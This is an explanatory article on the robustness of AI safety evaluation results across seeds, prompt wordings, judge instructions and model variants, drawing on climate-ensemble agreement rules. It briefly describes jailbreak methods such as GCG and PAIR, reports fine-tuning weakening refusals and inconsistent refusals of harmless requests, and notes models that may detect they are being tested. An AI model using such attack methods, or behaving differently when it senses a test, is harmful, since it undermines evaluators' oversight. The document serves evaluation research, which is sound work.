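# When does an AI safety evaluation result count as robust across seeds, prompts and model variants?

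## What is claimed when a safety result is called robust?

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when its behaviour could do harm. In a common form, an evaluator sends a language model a fixed list of harmful requests, a grader labels each answer as safe or harmful, and the evaluator reports the percentage of harmful answers. Developers and regulators can cite that percentage when they argue that a model is safe enough to release, or safer than the one before it.

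The percentage can change even when the model stays the same. Larsen (2026) reports in *The Instability of Safety* that a language model was given the same request for harmful instructions twenty times. The model refused three times, gave a hedged, partial answer nine times and answered in full eight times. Between runs, Larsen varied the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and the seed, the number that starts a random process.

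Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) had included this request and run it once. If the model happened to refuse, the record would look the same as that of a model that refuses every time. The run establishes only that the model produced this text with this wording, seed and temperature, and that a grader put this label on it. To conclude that "the model refuses this request", the evaluator has to assume that one answer can stand for the rest, an assumption that Larsen finds implicit in single-run safety testing. Calling the result robust turns that assumption into a claim that people can check, that the result would hold with a different seed, wording, grader or version of the model.

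### From a prompt to a percentage

An evaluation protocol specifies which items the test includes, what the prompts look like, how the evaluator queries the model and how the outputs are scored. This breakdown comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document by NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The document mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but a refusal test follows the same steps.

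A list of a few hundred harmful requests is a selection from all the harmful requests people might make, and a different selection would give a different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, therefore separates performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of the latter are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions were chosen. So two models can differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ across the wider set.

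Each item then needs a wording. The same request can be phrased as a question or an order, in one sentence or four, with or without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). A prompt variant is a rewording or reformatting that should keep the meaning. A person chooses the wording rather than drawing it at random, and someone else could reasonably have chosen another.

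Chance enters when the model answers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the mechanism. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature. In the worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the runner-up 0.202. With the same scores, halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 0.869, while doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453 and makes the less likely candidates more probable.

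The software then picks a token. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. At a temperature of 1, the top token's stretch runs from 0 to 0.637, so a draw of 0.5 selects it. At a temperature of 2, that stretch ends at 0.453, and the same draw selects the runner-up. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the longer text, so one different draw near the start can change the whole answer. An answer that opens with an apology will probably continue differently from one that opens with a list of ingredients.

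An algorithm generates the random-looking draws from the sampling seed, so the same seed gives the same draws in the same order. If the model, prompt, software and hardware are also fixed, the answer will repeat exactly. A new seed gives new draws from the same probabilities.

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to remove this variation, since the software then normally takes the highest-scoring token every time. That removes the deliberate sampling, but runs can still differ. One reason, Hydari and Iqbal explain, is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter how the hardware groups and rounds its sums. This shifts the scores slightly, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen and therefore the rest of the answer. Users of a commercial service can't control which other requests are in the batch.

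Next, a judge, which is a person or increasingly a language model, decides whether the answer is harmful. The judge's written criteria also involve choices. Larsen's judges sorted answers into refusal, partial help and compliance. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests, uses a yes-or-no label. Under its criteria, an answer with warnings still counts as harmful if the harmful behaviour occurs alongside them, a vague or very short answer does not, and faulty code does if it is a clear attempt at the behaviour. Some of the answers that Larsen labels "partial" would therefore count as harmful under HarmBench's criteria.

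A language model used as a judge has its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues that "the judge" should mean the model together with that prompt, because rewording the grading instructions can change the verdict. A judge model may also sample its verdict, and Larsen found cases in which the same judge labeled identical texts differently.

Last comes the arithmetic that turns labels into a reported figure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether a percentage counts individual answers or requests with at least one success among several attempts, and whether "success" means that the model failed to refuse or that it gave help someone could use. This can sound like bookkeeping. Larsen's single request, with its twenty answers already labelled, gives all of the following figures:

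| What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that comply in full | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Answers that comply in full or in part | 17 of 20, or 85% |
| Requests with at least one full answer | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Requests where most answers comply in full | 0 of 1, or 0% |

The harmful-response rate here is the share of answers that the judge labels harmful. The first two rows give this rate under a lenient judge and a strict one.

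The model can vary too. Training is a random process with its own seed. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the training seed set the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the training examples, while the data, the recipe and the number of steps stayed the same. Two models trained this way with different seeds are model variants. So are two checkpoints of one training run, large and small versions of a model, a model and a fine-tuned version of it, or models from different families. NAAIMES warns that even the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, for instance because one of them stores the weights at lower numerical precision.

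It matters which of these changes are random and which the evaluator chooses. Repeating a test with new seeds averages out random variation, but if the wording stays the same, it can't show how the model responds to another wording. If an evaluator tries two wordings only once each, the answers may differ by chance alone. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) raises this objection to single-sample comparisons in general. An error bar next to a score usually covers only some of the sources of variation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, is unusually explicit about this. It separates variation due to the choice of items, run-to-run chance, and prompting or scoring decisions, and it states that its own intervals cover only the choice of items.

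### Level, comparison and absence

"Robust" is an incomplete description until someone specifies what changed and what stayed the same. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated acceptable behaviour, under specified conditions and by stated criteria. A safety result can be robust across seeds but fragile across prompt wordings, and its report should include both facts. What counts as a result holding also depends on the type of safety property (a claim about the model's behaviour that an evaluation tests).

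The first kind of claim, a level claim, is that a rate is below a stated limit, such as "the model gives harmful answers to fewer than 2% of these requests". It holds robustly if the rate stays under 2% for every seed, wording, judge and model variant in a stated set. A fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would leave the claim intact, whereas a rise from 1.9% to 2.1% would break it, so the distance from the limit matters as much as the amount of movement. The evaluator must decide beforehand whether the limit applies to the average over the wordings or to the worst of them. A model with an average of 1% may have a rate of 9% on one phrasing, and a user who happens on that phrasing faces the higher rate.

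A comparison claim is about the direction of a difference, such as "the new version gives harmful answers less often than the old one". Both rates can shift a good deal without affecting the claim, provided that they shift together. If a lenient judge finds harmful answers in 4% of the new version's responses and 6% of the old one's, and a strict judge finds 10% and 15%, both judges rate the new version safer, though their figures differ. The claim is robust if the difference keeps its sign across the changes tested. The usual mistake is to compare a single score from each model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* points out that "A scored x, B scored y, therefore B is worse" assumes a second training run of A would score x again, which the paper's researchers had never checked.

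A stable sign may not be enough for a result to count as robust. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which concerns the reanalysis of published empirical research, distinguishes three ways a conclusion can change under other defensible analyses: its direction can flip, its effect can shrink while the direction holds, or it can lose statistical significance while keeping its direction and size. A safety measure that cuts harmful answers by half under one wording and by a fiftieth under another has a stable sign, but few people would want to base a release decision on it. The paper also notes that different defensible ways of measuring can amount to different questions, which happens easily in safety testing. If one judge counts failures to refuse, another counts useful instructions, and they rank two models differently, the rankings may not contradict each other.

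Absence claims, such as "the model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent" or "it does so less than once in a million requests", are the hardest to handle. Each run without the behaviour is consistent with the claim, but also with a behaviour too rare for the test to catch. Unanimity among runs is therefore easy to get and proves little. One genuine counterexample refutes "never" however many runs are clean, so a majority vote among runs would be the wrong way to decide it. One counterexample need not refute "less than once in a million", but the evaluator needs a great many runs to draw any conclusion about it.

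An absence claim can also fail because the evaluator looked in the wrong place. Models sometimes say in their output that they seem to be in a test, and evaluators search the transcripts for such remarks. NAAIMES cautions that finding none does not rule out that the model has noticed the test. "Robustly absent" has to mean absent under conditions where the behaviour could have occurred and the evaluator could have seen it.

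### Robust findings and robust models

Much of the machine-learning literature instead uses "robustness" to mean a property of the model. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) gives a typical definition: a trained model's capacity to keep performing reliably when its inputs change in specified ways. It divides these changes into deliberate attacks and changes without malicious intent, such as sensor noise or bad weather. For language models, the best-known attack is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a refusal.

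Here, "robust" describes the finding rather than the model. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) makes this distinction for official statistics, separating the robustness of a model from the robustness of the assessment of its accuracy. If a jailbreak defeats a model under every seed, with every judge and in every checkpoint, the model is not robust, but the finding that the jailbreak works is. Conversely, a report that a model withstood the same jailbreak may rest on one lucky seed, so the model appears robust although the result is fragile.

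These senses of "robust" overlap. A claim may be about attacks, for example that a named jailbreak succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. The attack is then part of the test conditions, and the evaluator can vary seeds and judges as usual. The overlap is harder to handle with wording, because an evaluator who writes ten paraphrases of a request samples the ways ordinary people might phrase it, while an attacker keeps trying phrasings until one works. Stable results across ten well-meant paraphrases support a claim about similar phrasings, but they give little assurance about what a determined search would find.

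### Why look to climate science?

When an evaluator reruns a test with other seeds, wordings and models, the results do not quite agree. A set of runs on one question, read together, is called an ensemble. To call the result robust, someone still has to decide what the runs must agree on, how much agreement is enough, and whether ten similar runs should count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Climate scientists have worked with ensembles, or sets of model runs, for decades. In an initial-condition ensemble, they run one climate model, a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans and land, many times from slightly different states. Because the climate system is chaotic, small differences in starting temperature or wind lead to different sequences of weather, and the runs show how much the results vary by chance alone. In a multi-model ensemble, research groups run different models under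 the same scenario, such as the same future greenhouse gas emissions. Those models differ in their software and in how they represent physical, chemical and biological processes, so their results differ because of how the groups built them as well as by chance.

Rerunning one language model with new sampling seeds is something like restarting one climate model from new initial states, and testing several model families is something like assembling a multi-model ensemble. The analogy may have limits, but climate scientists face a severe form of the same practical problem. Governments want to know now which projections they can rely on, and nobody can wait until the end of the century to find out which model was right. Climate scientists have therefore had to write down and defend criteria for when agreement among imperfect models justifies a confident statement.

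Many climate projections are comparisons, such as whether a region will be wetter or drier than it is today. These projections have a direction, so one can count the climate models that agree on it. A claim that a harmful-response rate stays below 2% specifies a limit rather than a direction, and a claim that a behaviour never occurs offers even less to count. A rule that suits rainfall projections may therefore apply to some safety claims but not others.

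## How far do safety results move when the seed, prompt, judge or model changes?

The right strictness for an agreement rule depends on how much safety results move in practice. Since 2025, several research groups have measured this by rerunning a safety test with one or two parts changed. The results moved by between 0 and 24 percentage points, depending on which part changed and what the researchers counted.

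### Sampling seeds

The request that drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones comes from a larger experiment by Larsen, who tested four fairly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The number before the B is how many billions of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) the model has. Larsen gave each model 876 harmful requests, drawn from HarmBench and an older list called AdvBench, twenty times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

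Larsen summarises the answers to each request with a Safety Stability Index:

SSI = (number of answers with the most common label) / (number of answers)

The index is 1 if all twenty answers have the same label. It can't fall below a third, because there are only three labels. The request above has an index of 9/20, or 0.45, and Larsen calls any request with an index under 0.8 unstable. The flip rate is a cruder measure. It is the percentage of requests whose answers don't all have the same label, so a request with one differing answer in twenty counts as much as one with an even split.

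The flip rate was 18.4% for Gemma 3, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, 27.3% for Llama 3.1 and 27.7% for Qwen 3. Far fewer requests were unstable, between 6.7% and 12.0% depending on the model, so most of the requests that flipped did so because of a few stray answers. When Larsen merged partial help with refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so in more than half of the requests that flipped, the model switched only between partial help and refusal and never fully complied.

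A flip rate also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives an unusual answer to a request 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one flip is 23% in five runs and 64% in twenty. Larsen's 18–28% comes from twenty runs at mixed temperatures, so an evaluator who ran the same models five times would report a lower rate.

Flips remained even at temperature 0, affecting between 4.9% of requests (Gemma 3) and 12.0% (Qwen 3) across five seeds. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 produced five identical answers for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%, probably because of the rounding differences in batched computation described earlier.

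When all five answers to a request are identical, any change of label must come from the judge. This happened for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so the judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. It could have caused about 50 of the 81 if it changed labels at the same rate on the rest of Qwen 2.5's answers, though requests that draw identical answers may not be typical. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which likely made its labels less consistent.

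A similar check on other models found no flips. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, five times each at temperature 0. The safety label never changed for either model, even though DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats. With 370 requests, the true flip rate could still be up to 1%. Their judge ran at temperature 0 and had only two labels, harmful or not, so it had fewer ways to flip than Larsen's. The models may also be steadier than those Larsen tested. Larsen cautions that the results for models of 7 to 12 billion parameters may not apply to larger ones, and neither experiment included a frontier model of 2026.

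Larsen also compared single answers from Llama 3.1 with the most common label among all twenty answers, this time using a larger Llama model as the judge. A single answer's label matched 92.5% of the time. Using the majority label from three answers raised the match to 95.1%, from five to 96.3% and from ten to 97.8%. Single answers matched less often at the higher temperature. Measured against the majority of five seeds at the same temperature, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

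Larsen gives these figures for only one model, but the single-run figure for the others can be calculated from the stability index, which equals the probability that a randomly picked answer matches the most common label. The index averaged 0.965 for Gemma 3 and 0.938 for both Qwen models, so one run would mislabel about 3.5% of requests for Gemma 3 and 6.2% for each Qwen model.

Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth", but that label can understate the risk. The request with eight full answers out of twenty is labeled "partial", yet a user who asks a few times will probably get the full instructions. Across the four models, 454 model-request pairs (13% of the total) produced at least one full answer, and for those pairs Larsen puts the median expected number of attempts to get one at two. A 7.5% error on individual requests shifts a benchmark score by less than 7.5 points, because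 some requests look safer than they are and others look less safe, and these errors partly cancel in the total.

Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 about copyright, such as requests to reproduce a passage from a book. About 100 of these were unstable, with an average index of 0.568. Requests about hacking averaged 0.862, and the 15 about self-harm averaged 0.990, with none unstable. Larsen sorted the requests after the fact and presents the analysis as exploratory, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to the sorting. A benchmark's overall flip rate may therefore depend more on how many copyright requests it contains than on how the model handles requests for weapons.

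Seed noise is less of a worry when the effect is large. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, edited six open models by scaling up the internal components that seemed to recognise harmful requests and trigger refusals. They then attacked the models with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters which, when added to a harmful request, gets the model to comply. Their safety rate is the percentage of attacked requests that still get a safe answer. They tested each model with five sampling seeds, on 100 requests per seed:

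| Model | Original, mean ± standard deviation | Edited, mean ± standard deviation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2 ± 2.8 | 99.4 ± 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.8 ± 1.8 | 95.4 ± 1.4 | 39.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8 ± 4.8 | 95.0 ± 0.6 | 50.2 |
| Guanaco 7B | 13.0 ± 2.7 | 53.8 ± 3.6 | 40.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 ± 3.2 | 93.4 ± 1.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55.6 ± 2.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 44.4 |

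The standard deviation measures how far the five runs typically lie from their mean. Even the smallest gain is several times larger than the standard deviation, so a different seed is unlikely to reverse the comparison.

The gains also depended on the attack. When Chu and colleagues reran the GCG search against the edited models, as a determined attacker would, the gain fell to 8 points for Guanaco and 26 for Mistral. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, Llama 3 gained only 2 points, less than the original model's seed noise in the table. Elsewhere, the paper reports a safety rate of 87% for the edited Mistral from a single run. Something besides the seed probably differed between the two Mistral tests, because 87% is eight points below the mean of 95.0 across seeds, which has a standard deviation of 0.6. Chu and colleagues, however, attribute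 such discrepancies to seed variance.

### The judge

Larsen used two judges on the same Llama 3.1 answers, and the flip rate was 32% with one and 27.3% with the other. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept both the answers and the judge model fixed and changed only the judge's instructions.

Zhang gave each of HarmBench's 400 requests to six models and collected one answer from each model at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer under twelve sets of instructions, all of which define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The instructions tell the judge either to break the answer into separate claims and assess each one, or to give a verdict on the whole answer. They also either give the judge the role of an experienced safety expert or just state the task. Zhang wrote three wordings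 of each of the four combinations.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest rate | Swing in points | Largest swing within one combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

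(Some swings differ from the gap between the rounded rates by a tenth of a point.)

The last column is the most troubling because it shows most of the movement even though the instructions it compares have the same structure and the same kind of framing, and differ only in phrasing. The third wording of each combination was usually the strictest. Where one version called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator", the stricter one called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". It would be hard to predict which of those two phrases produces the higher rate.

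A level claim isn't robust to this much variation unless the measured rates are far from the limit. If a regulator had required DeepSeek V3 to stay under 20%, the model would have passed with three of the twelve instructions and failed with the other nine. GPT-4.1 would get the same verdict with all twelve under almost any sensible limit.

Claims comparing models held up better. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every set of instructions, though its lead over GPT-4.1 varied from 10 to 32 points. The order was less certain for models with similar rates. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine sets of instructions, a lower one under two, and the same rate under one. To see whether such reversals depended on the particular requests, Zhang drew a thousand new samples from the 400 requests. In 83.6% of them, the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet reversed between at least two sets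 of instructions. A high percentage is expected here, because two nearly tied models compared under twelve sets of instructions will show a reversal most of the time.

MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 swapped places in the safety ranking in 51.5% of the samples, so the paper's figures don't support Zhang's claim that MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model is stable.

Changing the judge's instructions moved the harmful-response rate for HarmBench's 100 copyright requests by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text, for example, is harmful, so the wording of the instructions decides the verdict. Larsen's result for copyright was similar, but both studies drew on HarmBench and so probably used many of the same requests. The small swings in other categories aren't always reassuring. The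 rate for chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3 points, which is large relative to its average of only 5.5%. The rate for harassment requests didn't move because the judge found no harmful answers to them under any instructions.

These results don't show which instructions are right, because Zhang had no human labels to compare them with and the judge was also one of the six models being tested. In a second experiment, Zhang used three judge models, and the verdicts agreed less than before. But one of those models did all the grading with the third, strict wordings, so the experiment can't separate the effects of judge model and wording.

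### Training seeds

Almost no one can afford to train a large model from scratch many times with different seeds, so the evidence on training seeds comes from fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the known effect that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of everyday instructions and answers. They trained each pairing of model and data with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and scored every checkpoint on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions. The harmfulness score is the share of instructions that a judge model labels as carried out.

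The widest gap in the experiment appeared in the Llama models after four training passes through the Dolly dataset. Their scores ran from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 instructions out of 440, though only the seed differed. Fraser and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap includes some sampling noise as well as the effect of training.

The main finding still held. Every pairing of model and data gave a substantially higher harmfulness score than the original model, and a rise that large is visible whichever seed the developer used. Seeds matter more when the difference between two fine-tuned models is small. If a developer trained one model with a new method and one without it, and the first scored five points lower, the seeds alone could have produced the improvement.

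Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the fine-tuned Llama models. But the score ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded that raising the temperature lowered the score.

They also tested individual models five times each without retraining. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'. An evaluator who measures the noise in an original model's scores therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned version's scores will be equally steady.

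### The wording of the request

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the usual wording of a harmful request gives a fair picture of a model. They prepared five versions of each of 370 requests: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered all of them at temperature 0, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. A person who labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts mostly agreed with the judge in both Chinese and English.

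| Model | Harmful in original wording | Lowest and highest rate over five wordings | Harmful in at least one wording | Harmful only in a rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3–13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3–7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8–15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5–14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8–20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

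No rewording was reliably more dangerous than the original across models. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the original on each model, and six of the twenty comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Five were improvements. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests changed from safe to harmful and responses to 2 changed from harmful to safe. They note that the tests had limited power and may have missed smaller effects.

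The models often failed on different requests in different wordings, which overall rates can hide. In the clearest case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmful-response rate of 15.1% in the original, Chinese and mixed-language versions, but 5.4% of requests got a safe answer in the original and a harmful one in some other version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was no higher than 15% in any single wording, but nearly 28% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the five. If the limit were 20%, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pass on each wording separately but fail if a request counted as unsafe whenever any of its wordings got a harmful answer.

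Which of two models appears safer can also change with the language or wording of the prompt. In English, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 28 of the 370 requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 55. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini gave 50 harmful answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 29. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of harmful answers among the five models with the original wording, but the second-lowest when the requests were phrased as indirect questions.

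Some of that last change may come from differences in what the prompts asked for. The judge also rated whether each rewording kept the harmful intent, and it found that 82.4% of the indirect questions did, compared with 92% to 94% of the other rewordings. A request for instructions had sometimes turned into an abstract question, which is easier to answer harmlessly. With any prompt variant, an evaluator has to show that the new wording still asks for the same thing before treating a different answer as instability. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the rewordings that had preserved the intent, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer barely changed; for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

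Zhou and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese than in English (58.6% of requests against 71.4%) yet gave fewer harmful answers (7.8% against 14.9%). The model would therefore look less safe in Chinese on a benchmark that counts refusals, but safer on one that counts harmful answers. They cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden harmful content that came later, so the harmful-answer rates could be too low.

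Three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation software and tended to fail on the same requests, so the four together are weaker evidence than four unrelated rewordings would be. The indirect questions, which came from a different source, exposed failures that the other three did not, in 1.1% to 4.6% of requests for the three models that Zhou and colleagues report.

Refusals of harmless requests are also unstable. Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless prompts through the same process, and between 6% and 18% of them got an answer in the original wording but a refusal in at least one other. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies cases where a model accepts one phrasing of a harmless request and rejects a close paraphrase. It found that models with higher refusal rates aren't always less consistent, so a refusal rate can't be used to measure consistency.

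### From one model to another

Some findings have the same direction across models but differ in size. All six models that Chu and colleagues edited became safer under the GCG attack, with gains of 19 to 64 points. All four of Larsen's models flipped on some requests. But these models are fairly similar, all open and with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a frontier system.

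Other findings change direction. When Fraser and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuning made the model less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers, and they found a reference to a safety evaluation in the fine-tuning log. If they are right, the reversal comes from OpenAI's service and is little evidence of how fine-tuning on harmless data affects GPT-4o-mini itself. The result would still matter to someone deciding whether to fine-tune through OpenAI, but a study of why fine-tuning weakens refusals would have to exclude it.

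Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe can even depend on which checkpoint is tested. In another experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly questions instead of the human-written ones. The model was safer than the original after one pass, but slightly less safe than the original after enough further passes.

The direction of temperature's effect isn't settled either. Fraser and colleagues saw more harmful answers from their fine-tuned Llama models at temperature 0.7 than at 0, and no clear effect for Mistral. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at temperature 1, and suspects that the models had become too incoherent to give useful answers.

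### Which figures can be compared

These sources of variation mostly can't be ranked from the figures, because some figures are counts of requests whose label changed and others are changes in an overall rate. A model can change its answer to many requests while its rate stays the same, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The gap between the highest and lowest result also tends to widen as an evaluator adds more variants, but the standard deviation doesn't.

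The closest thing to a fair comparison is DeepSeek V3, which Zhang and Zhou et al. both tested at temperature 0 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Its rate moved by 24.2 points when Zhang reworded the judge's instructions and by 13.2 points when Zhou et al. reworded the requests. But Zhang tried twelve wordings while Zhou et al. tried five, and Zhang used a different set of requests, far more of them about copyright, so these results don't establish that the judge matters more.

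| What changed | Study | What the figure measures | Result | What it can't be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed and temperature | Larsen, four models | Requests with any change of label in 20 answers | 18.4–27.7% of requests | Flip rates from fewer runs or from two labels |
| Sampling seed at temperature 0 | Larsen, four models | Requests with any change of label in 5 answers | 4.9–12.0% of requests | Results with a steadier judge, since this includes judge noise |
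| Repeat runs at temperature 0 | Zhou and colleagues, two models | Requests with any change of label in 5 repeats | 0 of 370 requests | Larsen's rates, which use three labels |
| Sampling seed under attack | Chu and colleagues, six models before and after editing | Standard deviation of the safety rate over 5 runs | 0.0–4.8 points | Any gap between highest and lowest |
| Judge's instructions | Zhang, six models | Highest minus lowest rate over 12 wordings | 2.1–24.2 points | Gaps over fewer wordings, or on sets with little copyright |
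| Training seed, with sampling noise | Fraser and colleagues, Llama 1B on Dolly | Highest minus lowest score over 5 trained models | 9 points in the most extreme case | Typical gaps, or the effect of training alone |
| Wording of the request | Zhou and colleagues, five models | Highest minus lowest rate over 5 wordings | 2.7–13.2 points | Changes in the answers to individual requests |
| Wording of the request | Zhou and colleagues, five models | Requests harmful only in a rewording | 5.4–13.0% of requests | Changes in an overall rate |

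## How do climate scientists decide that an ensemble agrees?

Whether a set of runs agrees when its highest and lowest results are 13 points apart depends on the rule someone chooses. Climate scientists have had to choose their rule in public because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, prints maps of projected rainfall and temperature that mark where models agree. The IPCC has changed its rule several times since its fourth assessment report (AR4) in 2007, partly because researchers found faults in earlier versions.

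To make such a map, researchers divide the Earth's surface into boxes, which were about 250 kilometres wide in AR4. For each box, they take one model's average rainfall over a future period and subtract its average over a reference period. They repeat this for every model and colour the box by the mean of the changes. The colour alone can mislead, because a mean increase of 5% could come from twenty models that each project about 5%, or from a few large increases that outweigh many decreases.

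### Counting signs

AR4's rule for rainfall was based only on the sign of each model's change, up or down. If at least 90% of the models agreed on the sign, the IPCC covered the area with dots (stippling). If fewer than 66% agreed, it left the area white to indicate that there was no reliable information about the direction of change. Areas in between were coloured but had no dots. With 21 models, an area needed 19 to agree to get dots, and it stayed white if only 13 agreed.

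Much of the rainfall map was white. *Mapping model agreement on future climate projections* (Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti, 2011) showed that the models often agreed in these areas, although people usually concluded that they contradicted each other. Rainfall varies from decade to decade even when nothing drives it to change, which climate scientists call internal variability. If global warming hardly affects rainfall in some place, each model will project a small increase or decrease there, depending on the weather it happened to simulate. The signs split and the box turns white, although all the models project very little change.

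Tebaldi and colleagues tested AR4's rule on eight runs of a single climate model, CCSM3, which differed only in their starting states. All eight runs respond to greenhouse gases in the same way because they come from the same model, so the ensemble can't contain any disagreement between models. The rule still left large areas white. Where there is no real change, each run is as likely to show an increase as a decrease, so fewer than six of the eight will share a sign about 71% of the time, and the rule leaves the area white.

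An evaluator of language models could easily use this test. Before applying an agreement rule to several models, the evaluator can apply it to repeated runs of one model that differ only in sampling seed. If the result is "the models disagree", the rule is counting sampling noise as disagreement between models.

People who plan for climate change need to know why a box is white. If the models project little change, a planner can rely on the historical record of wet and dry years and on the temperature projections, which are usually more reliable than those for precipitation. If half the models project much wetter conditions and the other half much drier ones, the planner should expect a large change but can't tell in which direction. Tebaldi and colleagues argue that these two situations require very different decisions, but AR4's map showed both as white.

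The fault hardly affected AR4's temperature maps. Warming is large compared with natural variation in temperature, even in small areas and over short periods, so most models agree on the sign and the agreement is real. The effect of greenhouse gases on rainfall is small compared with natural variation, particularly over the next few decades. A rule that counts signs can therefore work well for one quantity and badly for another in the same set of runs.

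### Noise first, then agreement

Tebaldi and colleagues proposed to ask about agreement only where there is a change to agree on. Their rule has two stages, and researchers apply it to each box in turn:

1. For each model, test whether the change is statistically significant. A t-test compares the difference between the two periods' averages with the scatter of the individual years in that model's run. The change is significant if scatter of that size would rarely produce such a large difference by chance.
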